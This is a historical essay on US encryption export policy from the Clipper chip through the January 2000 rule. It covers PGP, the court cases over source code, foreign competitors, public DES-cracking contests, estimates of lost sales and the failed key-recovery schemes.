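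AT&T's export sales are also consistent with the prediction that foreigners would rather have poor encryption than American escrow. Foreign buyers mostly chose the F model, whose 40-bit cipher Blaze had heard was "embarassingly" weak even for its length. After the State Department made Clipper products easy to export in February 1994, most foreign customers could have bought 80-bit encryption, with the US government holding the keys. But they may not have known how weak the F model was, and a few thousand sales are a small sample.

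Some governments liked the idea of escrow as long as the American government did not hold the keys. Shortly after the Clipper announcement, the British government began funding escrow research at the University of London. A design from Royal Holloway, one of the university's colleges, gave each user their own trusted third party, and the third parties worked together when their users communicated. This could have let each country keep its own citizens' keys, an option American officials had not offered with Clipper.

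### Distrust, cost, demand and the flaw

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip, but the timing does not fit this well. Industry had attacked the plan a year before the flaw became public, and a poll showing 80 percent opposition came out about three months before. The largest order came from the FBI, and the government had planned it since early 1993. Clipper had few private customers to lose when the flaw was revealed.

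AT&T and the government did not drop escrowed hardware in June 1994 either. AT&T was still selling Clipper telephones in the autumn of 1995, and the Cycomm agreement came 17 months after the news of the flaw. In July 1995 the trade press reported that the Defense Department planned to install 750,000 Fortezza cards, which used the same cipher and escrow agencies as Clipper. An unnamed NSA source had told CyberWire Dispatch that Blaze's paper was "a major embarrassment" but that the flaw would be fixed.

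The flaw probably hurt the chip's political support more than its sales. Officials had asked people to give up some privacy so that the police could listen to criminals, and now it appeared that a determined criminal could prevent this. Customers who disliked escrow might even have found the chip more attractive once Blaze had shown how to evade it. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end, but that key escrow would have failed anyway.

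Distrust is a better explanation, though it explains companies' decisions better than those of individual customers. A firm deciding whether to put the chip into a product knew exactly what the chip did. Customers might not have known, because AT&T did not feature the chip in its sales literature. The National Research Council remarked that they would have to know enough to ask a well-informed salesperson. In *Response to NAS Crypto Questions*, an unfriendly account of trying two of the devices at a hackers' conference, Shostack (1994) found that the manual did not mention Clipper but did disclaim responsibility if the government, or anyone else, tapped the buyer's telephone.

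Distrust of the escrow cannot fully explain why the Clipper chip found no buyers. Federal employees had less reason than anyone to fear it, and the government had already paid for their devices, yet most of the devices stayed in their boxes. Encrypting a call was also a nuisance. Garfinkel, who admired the engineering, reported that the two devices took about 15 seconds to set up a secure call and then delayed speech by 0.3 seconds in each direction. Both callers needed a device, so the first secure call required about $2,600 of equipment.

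The escrow chip had little to do with that price. The original DES model also cost $1,295. *Re: Seeking Clipper/Telephone Cost Estimates*, a mailing-list message (Adam, 1994), quotes a paper saying that a programmed Clipper chip cost about $26 in large quantities, while a competing developer said it would charge $10 for a similar chip without the wiretap feature. The $16 difference is just over 1 percent of the retail price, so AT&T's product would have been expensive even without escrow.

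It is hard to know whether many people would have bought AT&T's secure telephone without escrow, because AT&T withdrew the DES model before it had been on the market for long. The closest test is the P model, which offered Americans 56-bit encryption without escrow and did not sell in large numbers either. By 1997 no other secure telephone had reached a mass market. Clipper may have reduced demand for all secure telephones by removing the DES model and making buyers wait to see what the government would do next. But it seems more likely to me that most people in the mid-1990s were not worried enough about eavesdroppers to spend over $1,000 on protection.

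The sales figures are weaker evidence about escrow than they first appear. The government's purchase of 9,000 units failed to create a market for an expensive product, but we can't infer from that how customers would have reacted to escrow in something they already wanted, such as an ordinary telephone or a word processor.

The need for a special chip would have been a much greater handicap in cheaper products. An extra $26 is negligible in a $1,295 device but not in a modem or a copy of an e-mail program, and a program that people install from a disk cannot include a chip at all. Blaze considers this one of Clipper's fundamental problems. By the 1990s, a computer could often encrypt data in software at almost no extra cost, and Clipper would have made encryption expensive again.

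Officials saw early that requiring special hardware was a problem. In August 1993 NIST invited the software industry to help find a secure way to do escrow without it, and an informal working group of industry and government later explored the possibilities, as NIST reported after a workshop on key escrow. Meanwhile, anyone with a personal computer could already encrypt e-mail and files with programs that needed no chip, and some of the best were free.

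## Foreign encryption products and free software, 1991–1999

The best-known free program was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypts e-mail and files. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, rushed out the first version in June 1991 because he feared that Joe Biden's bill on government access would lead to a ban on such software. An acquaintance uploaded it to American bulletin boards and Internet sites, and copies soon reached users abroad.

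PGP encrypts each message with a new session key, encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, and sends both. Users generate their own keys, so no company or agency holds a copy that the police could demand. Zimmermann designed the cipher in the first version himself, and it turned out to be weak. Volunteers in several countries helped him rewrite the program, and in September 1992 some of them released version 2.0 from Europe and New Zealand. It used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys. When the White House announced the Clipper chip seven months later, people outside the United States already had PGP's source code and could maintain the program without American help.

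### Printed code and the courts

In early 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. As Kehl and colleagues point out, the uploads had gone only to sites in the United States. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

Stephen Walker, president of the security firm Trusted Information Systems, told a Senate subcommittee that the government itself had made a similar export. NIST had put a standard containing source code for DES on the Internet without an export warning, and computers in Denmark, Britain and Taiwan immediately copied it. NIST then moved the file to a directory with a warning notice, and soon both the file and the notice were available around the world. Walker (1994) complained that Zimmermann faced four years in prison for allegedly doing no more than NIST had done.

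In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about exporting a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The department replied that the book needed no licence but the disk did. In 1997 Zimmermann's company used this difference to export PGP 5.0. It printed the source code in books totalling more than 6,000 pages and shipped them to Europe. About 70 volunteers spent over 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors, and released an international version after a delay of a few months.

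Karn and two academics challenged the rules in court. They argued that source code is speech and that the government may not require a licence to publish it.

- **Karn** lost in March 1996. A district judge in Washington held that courts could not review the State Department's classification of the disk, and that the rules were aimed at what the code did and not at the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because responsibility for encryption had moved to the Commerce Department.
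- **Daniel Bernstein**, a doctoral student at Berkeley when the dispute began, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district judge in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the State Department's licensing scheme was unconstitutional. She ruled the same way on the Commerce rules in 1997. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that decision in September so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before they did.
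- **Peter Junger**, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs for a class. He lost in 1998, when a district judge treated source code as mainly functional. An appeals court reversed that ruling in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls.

These rulings had little immediate effect on exports. A month after Bernstein won in the appeals court, a Justice Department official told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that the rules remained in full effect, even for Bernstein's own software (*S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade*, 2002). The export law behind the Commerce rules had lapsed, and the president was keeping the rules in force with emergency powers. According to the magazine Government Technology, the government's lawyer in the cases thought a challenge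 on this point might do more damage than the free speech argument.

### Free code from Brisbane

PGP users had to install a program and learn to manage keys, but SSLeay, a free code library from Australia, let programmers build strong encryption into products whose users might never notice it. Netscape had published the specification for Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which a browser and a website use to agree on a session key and encrypt what they send. In 1995 Eric Young, a programmer in Brisbane, wrote SSLeay as his own version of SSL and, with Tim Hudson, gave it away. It contained full-strength ciphers, and anyone could use it, even in a commercial product.

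In England, Ben Laurie combined SSLeay with Apache, a free program for running websites that became the most widely used in 1996. A company outside the United States could then run a site with 128-bit encryption without US government approval. But the customer's browser also had to support it, and the browsers that Netscape and Microsoft exported were usually limited to 40 bits.

American programmers could not freely join in this work. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (2000), a guide for software developers, explains that the Commerce rules exempted most free software because it was publicly available, but did not extend this exemption to encryption. The rules also covered technical help that Americans gave to foreign encryption projects, and programs that contained no encryption but had a connection point where someone else could add it. If a foreign product contained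 American encryption code, sending it from one foreign country to another could require American permission. A foreign project that wanted to distribute its code freely therefore had good reason to refuse American contributions.

The rules also gave American companies a reason to hire experts abroad and keep them there. RSA Data Security, whose 40-bit ciphers had been part of the 1992 export deal, hired Young and Hudson. In January 1999 it opened a subsidiary in Brisbane to sell strong encryption from Australia. Other volunteers continued SSLeay under the name OpenSSL.

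### Foreign firms and American browsers

Foreign companies were already winning customers that American firms could not supply. Walker quoted a letter from Semaphore, a small American maker of network encryption equipment, listing business it had recently lost or expected to lose. In April 1993 Semaphore was refused permission to supply Hong Kong's immigration department in partnership with AT&T. All the competing bidders offered equipment from Racal, a British company that faced no such restriction. Semaphore also received discouraging advice about selling to a Norwegian telephone company and the Dutch police, and the NSA blocked an order from NATO. Semaphore might not have won all of these contracts, but the export rules stopped it from competing for some of them.

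The German company Brokat was founded in 1994 and grew quickly. According to a 1998 report by a committee that advised the Commerce Department, Brokat broke into Internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers (quoted in Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). It had 250 employees and half the European market for Internet-banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, because it had gone on to sell the banks other software for electronic commerce.

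Brokat's software could "top up" a 40-bit American browser to 128 bits for the length of a session, without replacing the browser. Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish firm, sold WebSecure, which sent the browser's traffic through a small program with 128-bit encryption. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning 1997) describes a third such product, SafePassage, which sat between a 40-bit browser and a 128-bit website.

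Foreign competitors had therefore taken over the encryption, while the American companies kept the browser. This was a smaller loss than the whole product, although Brokat's growth shows that a small component could lead to other sales. Because the encryption was foreign, the controls failed to protect the intelligence agencies' access even where an American product kept its market.

Foreign sellers advertised their freedom from American rules. Estonia's Cybernetica promised long keys and no back doors, and Germany's Utimaco guaranteed that no national escrow requirement weakened its products. The committee advising the Commerce Department reported that foreign governments and security firms often told customers that all American encryption products had a back door for the US government. That was untrue, but distrust of escrow had spread to American products that had none. The committee suspected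 that some of the misunderstanding was deliberate, though it also blamed Washington's continued promotion of key recovery, the later name for escrow-like schemes, for making the story believable.

### Breaking short keys in public

Sellers of strong encryption also benefited from public contests to break short keys. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, which wanted the controls relaxed, offered $1,000 for breaking a 40-bit key, $5,000 for 48 bits and $10,000 for 56 bits. Most entrants used idle time on computers that were already running, so they spent little on the attacks.

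| Date | Key | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40 bits | 250 computers at Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
| February 1997 | 48 bits | more than 3,500 computers on the Internet | 13 days |
| June 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | volunteers' computers | about 40 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | one purpose-built machine, under $250,000 | 56 hours |
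| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | the same machine and nearly 100,000 computers | about 22 hours |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation built the machine that won the DES-cracking contest in July 1998. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every DES key in nine days. According to Denning, the NSA had estimated that a $30 million Cray supercomputer would need a year and 87 days to break one key. That estimate was a poor guide to what an attacker could do with chips designed for the job, though it may have been right for a Cray. EFF published the design as a book, with the source code printed so that readers abroad could scan it.

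Trying every 40-bit key at 90 billion keys a second would take 12 seconds. The chips in EFF's machine could attack only DES, but someone could have built a similar machine for the ciphers in exported browsers.

A broken key exposed only the messages encrypted with it. Running continuously for three years, the EFF machine would have recovered about 240 DES keys, at roughly $1,000 each. That is far too much to pay for one stolen credit-card number but very little for a bank transfer or a confidential bid. A bank choosing software had little reason to accept a known weakness when a competitor offered 128 bits, though defenders of the controls could reasonably say, as in the Federalist Society's *Encryption Policy Debate*, that 40 bits remained strong enough for many uses.

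The demonstrations also made the government's next concession less valuable. In September 1998, two months after EFF's success, Vice President Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. JCP, a British software firm, soon advertised that amateurs had broken American "export-strength" encryption in 56 hours.

Long keys did not guarantee security. In 1995 two Berkeley students found that Netscape's browser generated keys so predictably that an attacker could guess one in less than a minute. A foreign product with a good cipher could have contained similar mistakes, and few customers could have detected them.

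### Eight hundred foreign products

Hoffman and colleagues, at George Washington University and a commercial laboratory, published the most thorough count of the foreign competition on 10 June 1999. They spent three weeks updating a database that Walker's firm had started in 1993. They posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, went through magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new entries by searching the web.

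"Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations" (1999) lists 805 hardware and software encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The paper also counts 512 foreign companies that made or distributed such products in at least 67 countries. At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used ciphers that the paper classes as strong, meaning stronger than DES. The most common was Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys.

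The report judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average, with good and bad examples of both. The laboratory had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years, but the report describes no systematic tests. Walker had reported in 1994 that several foreign DES programs he examined implemented the cipher correctly but sometimes took shortcuts, such as deriving the key from a phrase the user typed. American commercial products took the same shortcuts.

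Earlier counts from the same database show how supply grew:

| Date | Foreign products | Countries | American products |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1994 | 340 | 22 | 423 |
| December 1996 | 570 | 28 | 823 |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | not fully updated |

The number of foreign products more than doubled in five years. Some of that growth may come from better searching, since a product could exist for years before anyone counted it. Between 1994 and 1997, the number of American products grew faster than the number of foreign ones, and the foreign share (last column) fell from 45 to 41 percent, which complicates the story of American decline.

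Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group lobbying against the controls, helped pay for the 1999 survey, so its interpretation calls for caution, though anyone could check the list of products. The larger problem is that the list gives a program with a dozen users the same weight as one with millions. The *New York Times* noted on the day of publication that the report offered no evidence of actual use. A product count could be very misleading. Denning reports that in early 1997 RSA Data Security expected the number of copies of its encryption software in circulation to pass 100 million, and no comparable total exists for the foreign products.

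Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, made a similar objection before the Senate Commerce Committee that day. She said that foreign products were often less widely used than reported, less secure than advertised and harder to use, and that many were subject to export controls in their own countries. Those controls seem to have often been light, since Walker's firm had ordered DES products from several countries and received them within days.

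McNamara also testified that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted, and the available figures support her. Denning cites a December 1996 survey of nearly 650,000 public websites, which found that only 10 percent offered SSL. The FBI's computer forensics team encountered encryption in about 2 percent of its cases in 1994 and in 5 or 6 percent in 1996, a rise from about seven cases to between 25 and 30.

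Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar write in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) that the 1999 survey showed the export restrictions on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". This overstates the evidence. The survey shows that a determined buyer in almost any country could get strong encryption, but not how many more people would have used it if Microsoft and Netscape had been free to ship it to everyone. The agencies had worried most about encryption that was on by default in popular software, and the survey's list of 805 specialised products provides little evidence about that kind of encryption.

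### Estimates of lost sales

A study sponsored by 13 large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, predicted that the controls would cost American firms up to 30 percent of an expected $200 billion in computer-system sales in 2000. DRG (1996), in *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*, relayed the prediction from a newspaper report. The study assumed that a customer who could not get strong encryption might buy the whole system elsewhere. Customers did buy products like Semaphore's elsewhere, but those who bought Brokat's software kept their American browsers.

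In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports that the lead author, Erik Olbeter, called this the first systematic estimate from outside the high-tech industry. The total covered much more than encryption sales lost to foreign competitors. *Current Risks*, a page on a Stanford University website, lists lower confidence in electronic commerce, the resulting lost sales of networking equipment, and "spillover" effects. The institute also counted savings companies missed because they did not trust cheaper networks with their data.

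Those indirect losses depend on guesses about how fast electronic commerce would have grown with better encryption, which helps explain why the top of the range is almost three times the bottom. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, a news item circulated by McCullagh (1998), raised the question of whether the study was just someone's best guess. The institute put the combined cost of export controls and a key escrow system at up to $140 billion, about $44 billion more than the controls alone, or almost $9 billion a year for escrow. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated $200 million to $2 billion a year.

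Even an accurate figure for lost sales would overstate the cost to the country. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the workers and equipment that would have made the lost exports make something else instead, though less efficiently. From studies of other trade restrictions, he put the loss to the economy at 5 to 35 percent of the lost sales, probably near the middle of that range. If the computer companies' $60 billion figure were right, the economy would lose $3 billion to $21 billion.

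The $60 billion figure looks high. Elwell cites a 1995 study that estimated $10 billion to $40 billion in lost exports from all American export controls, which covered everything from machine tools to supercomputers. But he also notes that standard estimates leave out any lasting damage to innovation. Firms at the technological frontier may need world markets to pay for their research, and nobody had a reliable way to measure the damage from losing those markets.

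The Commerce Department and the NSA had studied the market in January 1996. They administered the controls, so they had reason to play down the harm, and they found that American software still dominated world markets. But they also reported that customers in many countries thought exportable American encryption was unsatisfactory. Some American businesses told the agencies that permission to export stronger algorithms could increase sales by "orders of magnitude", and that missing the early years of the market would make it very hard to compete later.

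The same study found that customers had no way to judge how strong a product was. Some chose foreign products because the labels named DES or another strong cipher, even when the products were less secure than advertised. A foreign competitor could therefore take a sale from an American firm without a better product, as long as the American product was known to be weak.

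## From licences in exchange for keys to nearly free export, 1995–2000

In July 1994, Vice President Gore wrote to Maria Cantwell, a congresswoman who had introduced a bill to loosen the export controls. According to NIST's later summary, he promised to work on exportable key escrow that could run in software, would not depend on classified ciphers and would let people outside government hold the keys. Over the next four years, officials tried to turn this promise into a deal that would let American companies export stronger encryption if they gave the authorities a way to recover the keys.

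### Sixty-four bits and an escrow agent

The first offer came on 17 August 1995. NIST's *Export Criteria Discussion Draft* (1995) proposed letting companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved escrow agents held the keys. Trying every 64-bit key would take about 585 years at a billion keys a second, compared with 18 minutes for 40-bit keys.

Key length should not have mattered to the police if escrow agents held every key. Michael Nelson of the White House and Clint Brooks of the NSA said the limit existed because nobody had yet proved escrow reliable, and the security agencies wanted a fairly weak cipher in case escrow failed. In a mailing-list message that September, someone who had heard Brooks say this called it an open declaration of what the NSA could break, and a foreign customer could have drawn the same conclusion.

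In November the government circulated detailed conditions, the *Draft Software Key Escrow Encryption Export Criteria* (1995). A program's escrowed encryption could not work until an escrow agent held the key. The US government, or a foreign government that had a formal agreement with Washington, had to certify the agent. Every encrypted message had to identify the agent and the key. Investigators could recover many keys after showing their authorisation once. The escrowed encryption could work only with products that met the same conditions.

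Without that last condition, users could have avoided escrow by communicating with people whose software lacked it. But it also prevented a company from using its new 64-bit encryption with a supplier who had PGP or any other existing product. Like the first owners of Clipper telephones, the first customers would have had almost nobody to exchange encrypted messages with.

There was some commercial demand for escrow. NIST reported that many companies wanted a backup copy of their keys in case an employee lost one or left. Denning's *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* describes one such product, from the bank Bankers Trust. Employees registered their private keys with one or more escrow agents chosen by their company, and a header on each message allowed an agent to recover that message's session key. The government hoped that businesses would buy such systems for their own reasons and that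 the police could then use them too.

In May 1996 a government working group proposed, in *Enabling Privacy, Commerce, Security and Public Safety in the Global Information Infrastructure* (McConnell and Appel, 1996), that users should have to deposit their private encryption keys, or equivalent information, in escrow before they could get a public-key certificate. Most users of public-key cryptography would need a certificate, because a stranger's public key is useful only to someone who knows that it belongs to that stranger. A certificate authority checks this and signs a certificate linking the person to the key. Joining would be voluntary, but anyone who stayed out would find it hard to prove their identity. Sceptics were already calling the plan "Clipper III", according to the newsletter Cipher (1996).

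McConnell and Appel acknowledged a concern that American products would not sell abroad if their keys were held in the United States, so they were willing to let European agents hold keys even before governments had agreed how to share them. They expected those agreements soon because they believed European countries were already moving towards escrow.

### A bargain over 56 bits

Later that month the National Research Council published its study of encryption policy. Its committee recommended relaxing the export controls gradually without abolishing them. It wanted products using 56-bit DES to be easy to export immediately, and stronger products to be exportable to approved foreign companies that agreed to hand over decrypted information on lawful request. The committee also opposed any law against unescrowed encryption inside the United States.

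The committee found that the controls had noticeably slowed the spread of cryptography, and that keeping some of them would give the intelligence agencies time to adjust. But it concluded that export rules could hold back products but not knowledge, and that wide use of encryption was inevitable.

In its *Administration Statement on Commercial Encryption Policy* (July 1996), the Clinton White House rejected the recommendation on 56-bit products. Officials argued that even 40-bit encryption would defeat the police if it became widespread without escrow, because a single wiretap could collect thousands of messages. They also opposed a Senate bill to free most exports. They compared key recovery to leaving a house key with a trusted neighbour, and said they might temporarily relax the controls if companies made "real, measurable commitments" to it.

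Gore announced the Clinton Administration's plan on 1 October 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years if they promised to build and sell products with key recovery. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length, so the 64-bit limit disappeared. After two years, exports of 56-bit products without key recovery would have to stop.

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton signed a memorandum transferring commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department, as the software industry had long wanted. He attached conditions in Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996). The most important exempted encryption from the usual requirement that the Commerce Department consider whether similar products were available abroad. Clinton had determined that exports could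 harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. He added that officials could not discuss the foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information.

The commerce secretary could still consider foreign competition, but did not have to. A company that lost a contract to a foreign rival could ask the secretary to consider the loss, but it had no legal right to a licence on those grounds. The transfer put a different department in charge but did not give exporters the legal argument that would have helped them most.

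The exemption was defensible, since the agencies had more to fear from strong encryption in every copy of Windows than from a specialised German product. The claim that the subject was too secret to discuss is less convincing. Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council committee had security clearances, and they concluded that classified details were not essential to the policy debate.

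Clinton's order also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on encryption exports. Until then the controls had mainly served the intelligence agencies. The order let officials use export rules to promote key recovery.

The 56-bit offer took effect on 30 December, through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department and later renamed BIS, required each manufacturer to submit a business and marketing plan for developing key-recovery products. It would judge the company's good faith by factors such as its research effort and how soon it would name a recovery agent. Permission to export lasted six months, and the bureau would renew it only if the company met the milestones in its plan. The government was now using export licences to influence what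 companies researched and sold, as well as what they shipped.

### Why key recovery did not catch on

In May 1997, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including the Clipper critics Whitfield Diffie and Matt Blaze, published a study of the government's requirements. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) argued that the government and its supposed customers wanted different things.

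A business might want to recover the key to a stored file, because losing the key could mean losing the file. It had almost no reason to recover the session key for a telephone call or a website visit, because the two devices could simply agree on another if something went wrong. The police, however, wanted the keys to communications above all, and wanted to get them without the user's knowledge, so the government's recovery agents would have to keep police access secret. A company could normally recover a key openly, with help from the employee who had lost it.

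Recovery agents also had to answer the government within two hours, at any time of day. In that time they had to check the investigator's identity and the legal authority for the request, find the right key and send it securely. Requests might come from more than 17,000 American law-enforcement agencies and from agencies abroad. Abelson and colleagues doubted that anyone knew how to run such a system safely on a global scale. Each agent's collection of keys would be a valuable target for thieves, and splitting the keys between two agents would at least double the agents' costs.

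Key recovery would also remove a protection called forward secrecy. Two telephones can destroy their session key when a call ends, so nobody can later decrypt a recording of the call. With key recovery, somebody must keep the means of decrypting the recording.

The paper explained why the system would be risky better than it estimated what the risks would cost. It gave no detailed calculation for its figure of "potentially many billions of dollars". The experts did not claim that every form of key recovery was impractical. Their best argument was that few companies would choose to pay for the expensive, secret and permanently staffed service that the government wanted, because they could back up their own files without it.

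The plan also needed other governments to take part, because otherwise foreign customers could buy from domestic suppliers whose products had no key recovery. Clinton appointed David Aaron as a special envoy to persuade them. In March 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted guidelines that left each government free to decide whether to require access to keys. The European Commission was more critical in October, warning that restrictions could stop law-abiding people from protecting themselves without keeping encryption away from criminals. In its 1999 foreign policy report, the Commerce Department said only that the OECD guidelines "allow for" a global system for managing keys.

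A few governments did try something similar. France already required key escrow in some circumstances, but announced in January 1999 that it would drop the requirement. In March 1997 Britain's Conservative government proposed licensing companies that provided encryption services to the public, and requiring them to make keys available to the authorities. The Labour government elected that May first made licensing voluntary and then, in 1999, dropped the link with escrow. In 2000 Parliament passed a law letting the authorities demand keys or decrypted information from people who had them, but it did not require anyone to deposit a key in advance.

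### The 1998 retreat and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Meanwhile, the United States had begun to make exceptions for particular users. In May 1997 the Commerce Department allowed banks to give customers around the world home-banking software with encryption keys of any length. In September 1998 it eased export rules for financial institutions in 45 countries, which covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70 percent of all financial institutions.

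Gore announced a broader change on 16 September 1998. American companies could export 56-bit products almost everywhere after one review, without a plan for key recovery. They could also use stronger encryption in their own foreign subsidiaries, and sell it to insurers, health organisations and online merchants in about 45 countries. The rule appeared on 31 December, the day the two-year bargain ended. Under the bargain's original terms, exports of 56-bit products without key recovery would have stopped that night. The new rule allowed them to continue and opened them to companies that had made no promises under the bargain.

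The government also accepted a looser kind of access. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), exporters could now get permission to sell 128-bit "recoverable" products, such as routers and firewalls. These let a company's own network administrator obtain the unencrypted information without an outside escrow agent. Police could go to the company with a court order. This suited large organisations but did not give police secret access to a private user's messages.

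In the same month, the United States persuaded other exporters to tighten one of their rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, then 33, that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members had agreed to control encryption of every strength, but they exempted mass-market software, so popular programs could be exported with keys of any length. On 3 December 1998 they ended that exemption for encryption above 64 bits and removed controls on all products with keys of 56 bits or less.

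American companies overstated their case when they said that foreign competitors faced no controls, since many competitors needed licences for specialised products. The Wassenaar agreement narrowed the difference between American and foreign rules, but each member applied the control list through its own laws, and the Commerce Department admitted that countries treated mass-market software and Internet downloads differently. Free, published software remained outside the controls, and Israel, which had a substantial encryption industry, was not a member.

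### The SAFE Act and the September 1999 announcement

Congress had been considering bills to free encryption exports since 1996. The one with the most support was the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which Bob Goodlatte, a Republican from Virginia, reintroduced in February 1999. It attracted 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than the 218 votes needed for a majority.

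The SAFE Act's passage was still uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service, three House committees approved versions that would have loosened the controls, but the Armed Services and Intelligence committees approved much more restrictive ones. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee approved a separate bill, the PROTECT Act. Neither bill went any further. With all 435 House members voting, the SAFE Act's sponsors alone would have been 32 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

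On 16 September 1999, the administration announced that it would drop most of the controls and let companies export encryption of any key length to almost any private customer after a technical review. Nine months earlier, the United States had persuaded its Wassenaar partners to limit mass-market products to 64-bit keys.

The administration also proposed a law, the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act, to limit how officials could use keys obtained under a court order and to fund an FBI centre that would help police deal with encryption. Later in the year it published draft export rules, which companies and privacy groups said were too narrow. The Commerce Department postponed the final rules, widened their treatment of published source code, and extended the "retail" category to goods sold by mail, by telephone or over the Internet.

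### What the January 2000 rule allowed

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. It removed the limit on key length for most exports, but the conditions depended on the product and the customer.

| Export | Permitted customers | Condition before export |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products, any key length | anyone, including governments | one technical review |
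| Other finished products, any key length | companies, individuals and other non-government users | one technical review |
| Other finished products, any key length | foreign governments | a licence |
| Published source code | anyone | send the bureau the web address or a copy |
| Any encryption | foreign subsidiaries of American companies | none |

None of these permissions covered Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Serbia and the parts of Afghanistan under Taliban control were also under embargo. In a news report on the rule, USIA (2000), the US government's information service, wrote that foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption, but the rule excluded nationals of the seven countries.

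A retail product had to be generally available to the public, for example through shops or in large numbers over the Internet. Customers had to be able to install it without much help, and its encryption had to be hard for them to change. This covered free downloads, ordinary operating systems and programs that used SSL, but not large routers or products customised for one buyer. The bureau defined "government" fairly narrowly, leaving out schools, civilian hospitals, banks and telephone companies. It said it might look favourably on licences for civil government uses such as taxes and pensions.

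For the review, the manufacturer had to describe its ciphers and key lengths and send a copy of the application to Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. If the bureau raised no objection within 30 days of receiving a complete application, the company could start exporting to private customers. It could later lengthen the keys, for example from 40 to 128 bits, without another review if a company official certified by letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

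Companies still had to report many exports twice a year. For a sale to a distributor, they reported the distributor's name, its address and the quantity sold. They did not have to report retail sales to individual consumers, free downloads or products with keys of 64 bits or less.

Programmers gained even more freedom. After notifying the bureau, they could post source code on a public website without checking where visitors came from. If somebody in Iran downloaded it, the posting alone would not prove that the programmer had knowingly exported it there. Americans could also help foreigners work with published code, which the old rules had discouraged. But companies generally could not use the new permission for a product with an open interface that let customers add their own encryption.

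The rule quickly reduced the number of licence applications. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) counted 1,094 in fiscal year 2000, down 37 percent from the year before. By the end of that fiscal year, the bureau had reviewed 1,077 items with keys longer than 64 bits under the new rule and classified 65 percent as retail.

In October, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* relaxed the controls again. It removed the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia, and ended the distinction between government and private customers there. The bureau made these changes to match new European rules.

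### Why the government gave way

Foreign encryption products had weakened the case for the controls, but they do not explain why the controls lasted until 2000. The surveys had counted hundreds of these products by 1994, yet in 1996 Clinton directed that officials need not take them into account. In early 1999 the Commerce Department still maintained that foreign competition did not seriously threaten American companies. A year later it described the new policy as a response to "international marketplace developments". The clearest evidence that foreign rules mattered comes from after the main reversal. In October 2000 the bureau kept a promise, made that January, to protect American exporters if the European Union freed encryption trade among its members.

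Industry had lobbied against the controls since at least 1992, so lobbying alone does not explain the timing either. But in talks that began in March 1998, companies also offered something in return. They promoted "recoverable" products and agreed to help the police understand new technology. The government also had less reason to keep the controls. It had justified the 56-bit bargain as a temporary step towards a worldwide key recovery system, and by the end of 1998 there was little prospect of one.

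Congress probably had more influence on the timing. The SAFE Act had majority support in the House, and three committees had approved it by the time of the September announcement. A new law could have taken decisions about encryption away from the administration for years. By changing its own rules, the administration kept the power to review products and tighten the controls again. But the bill was not certain to pass, and the announcement came exactly one year after Gore's 1998 promise to review the policy within a year.

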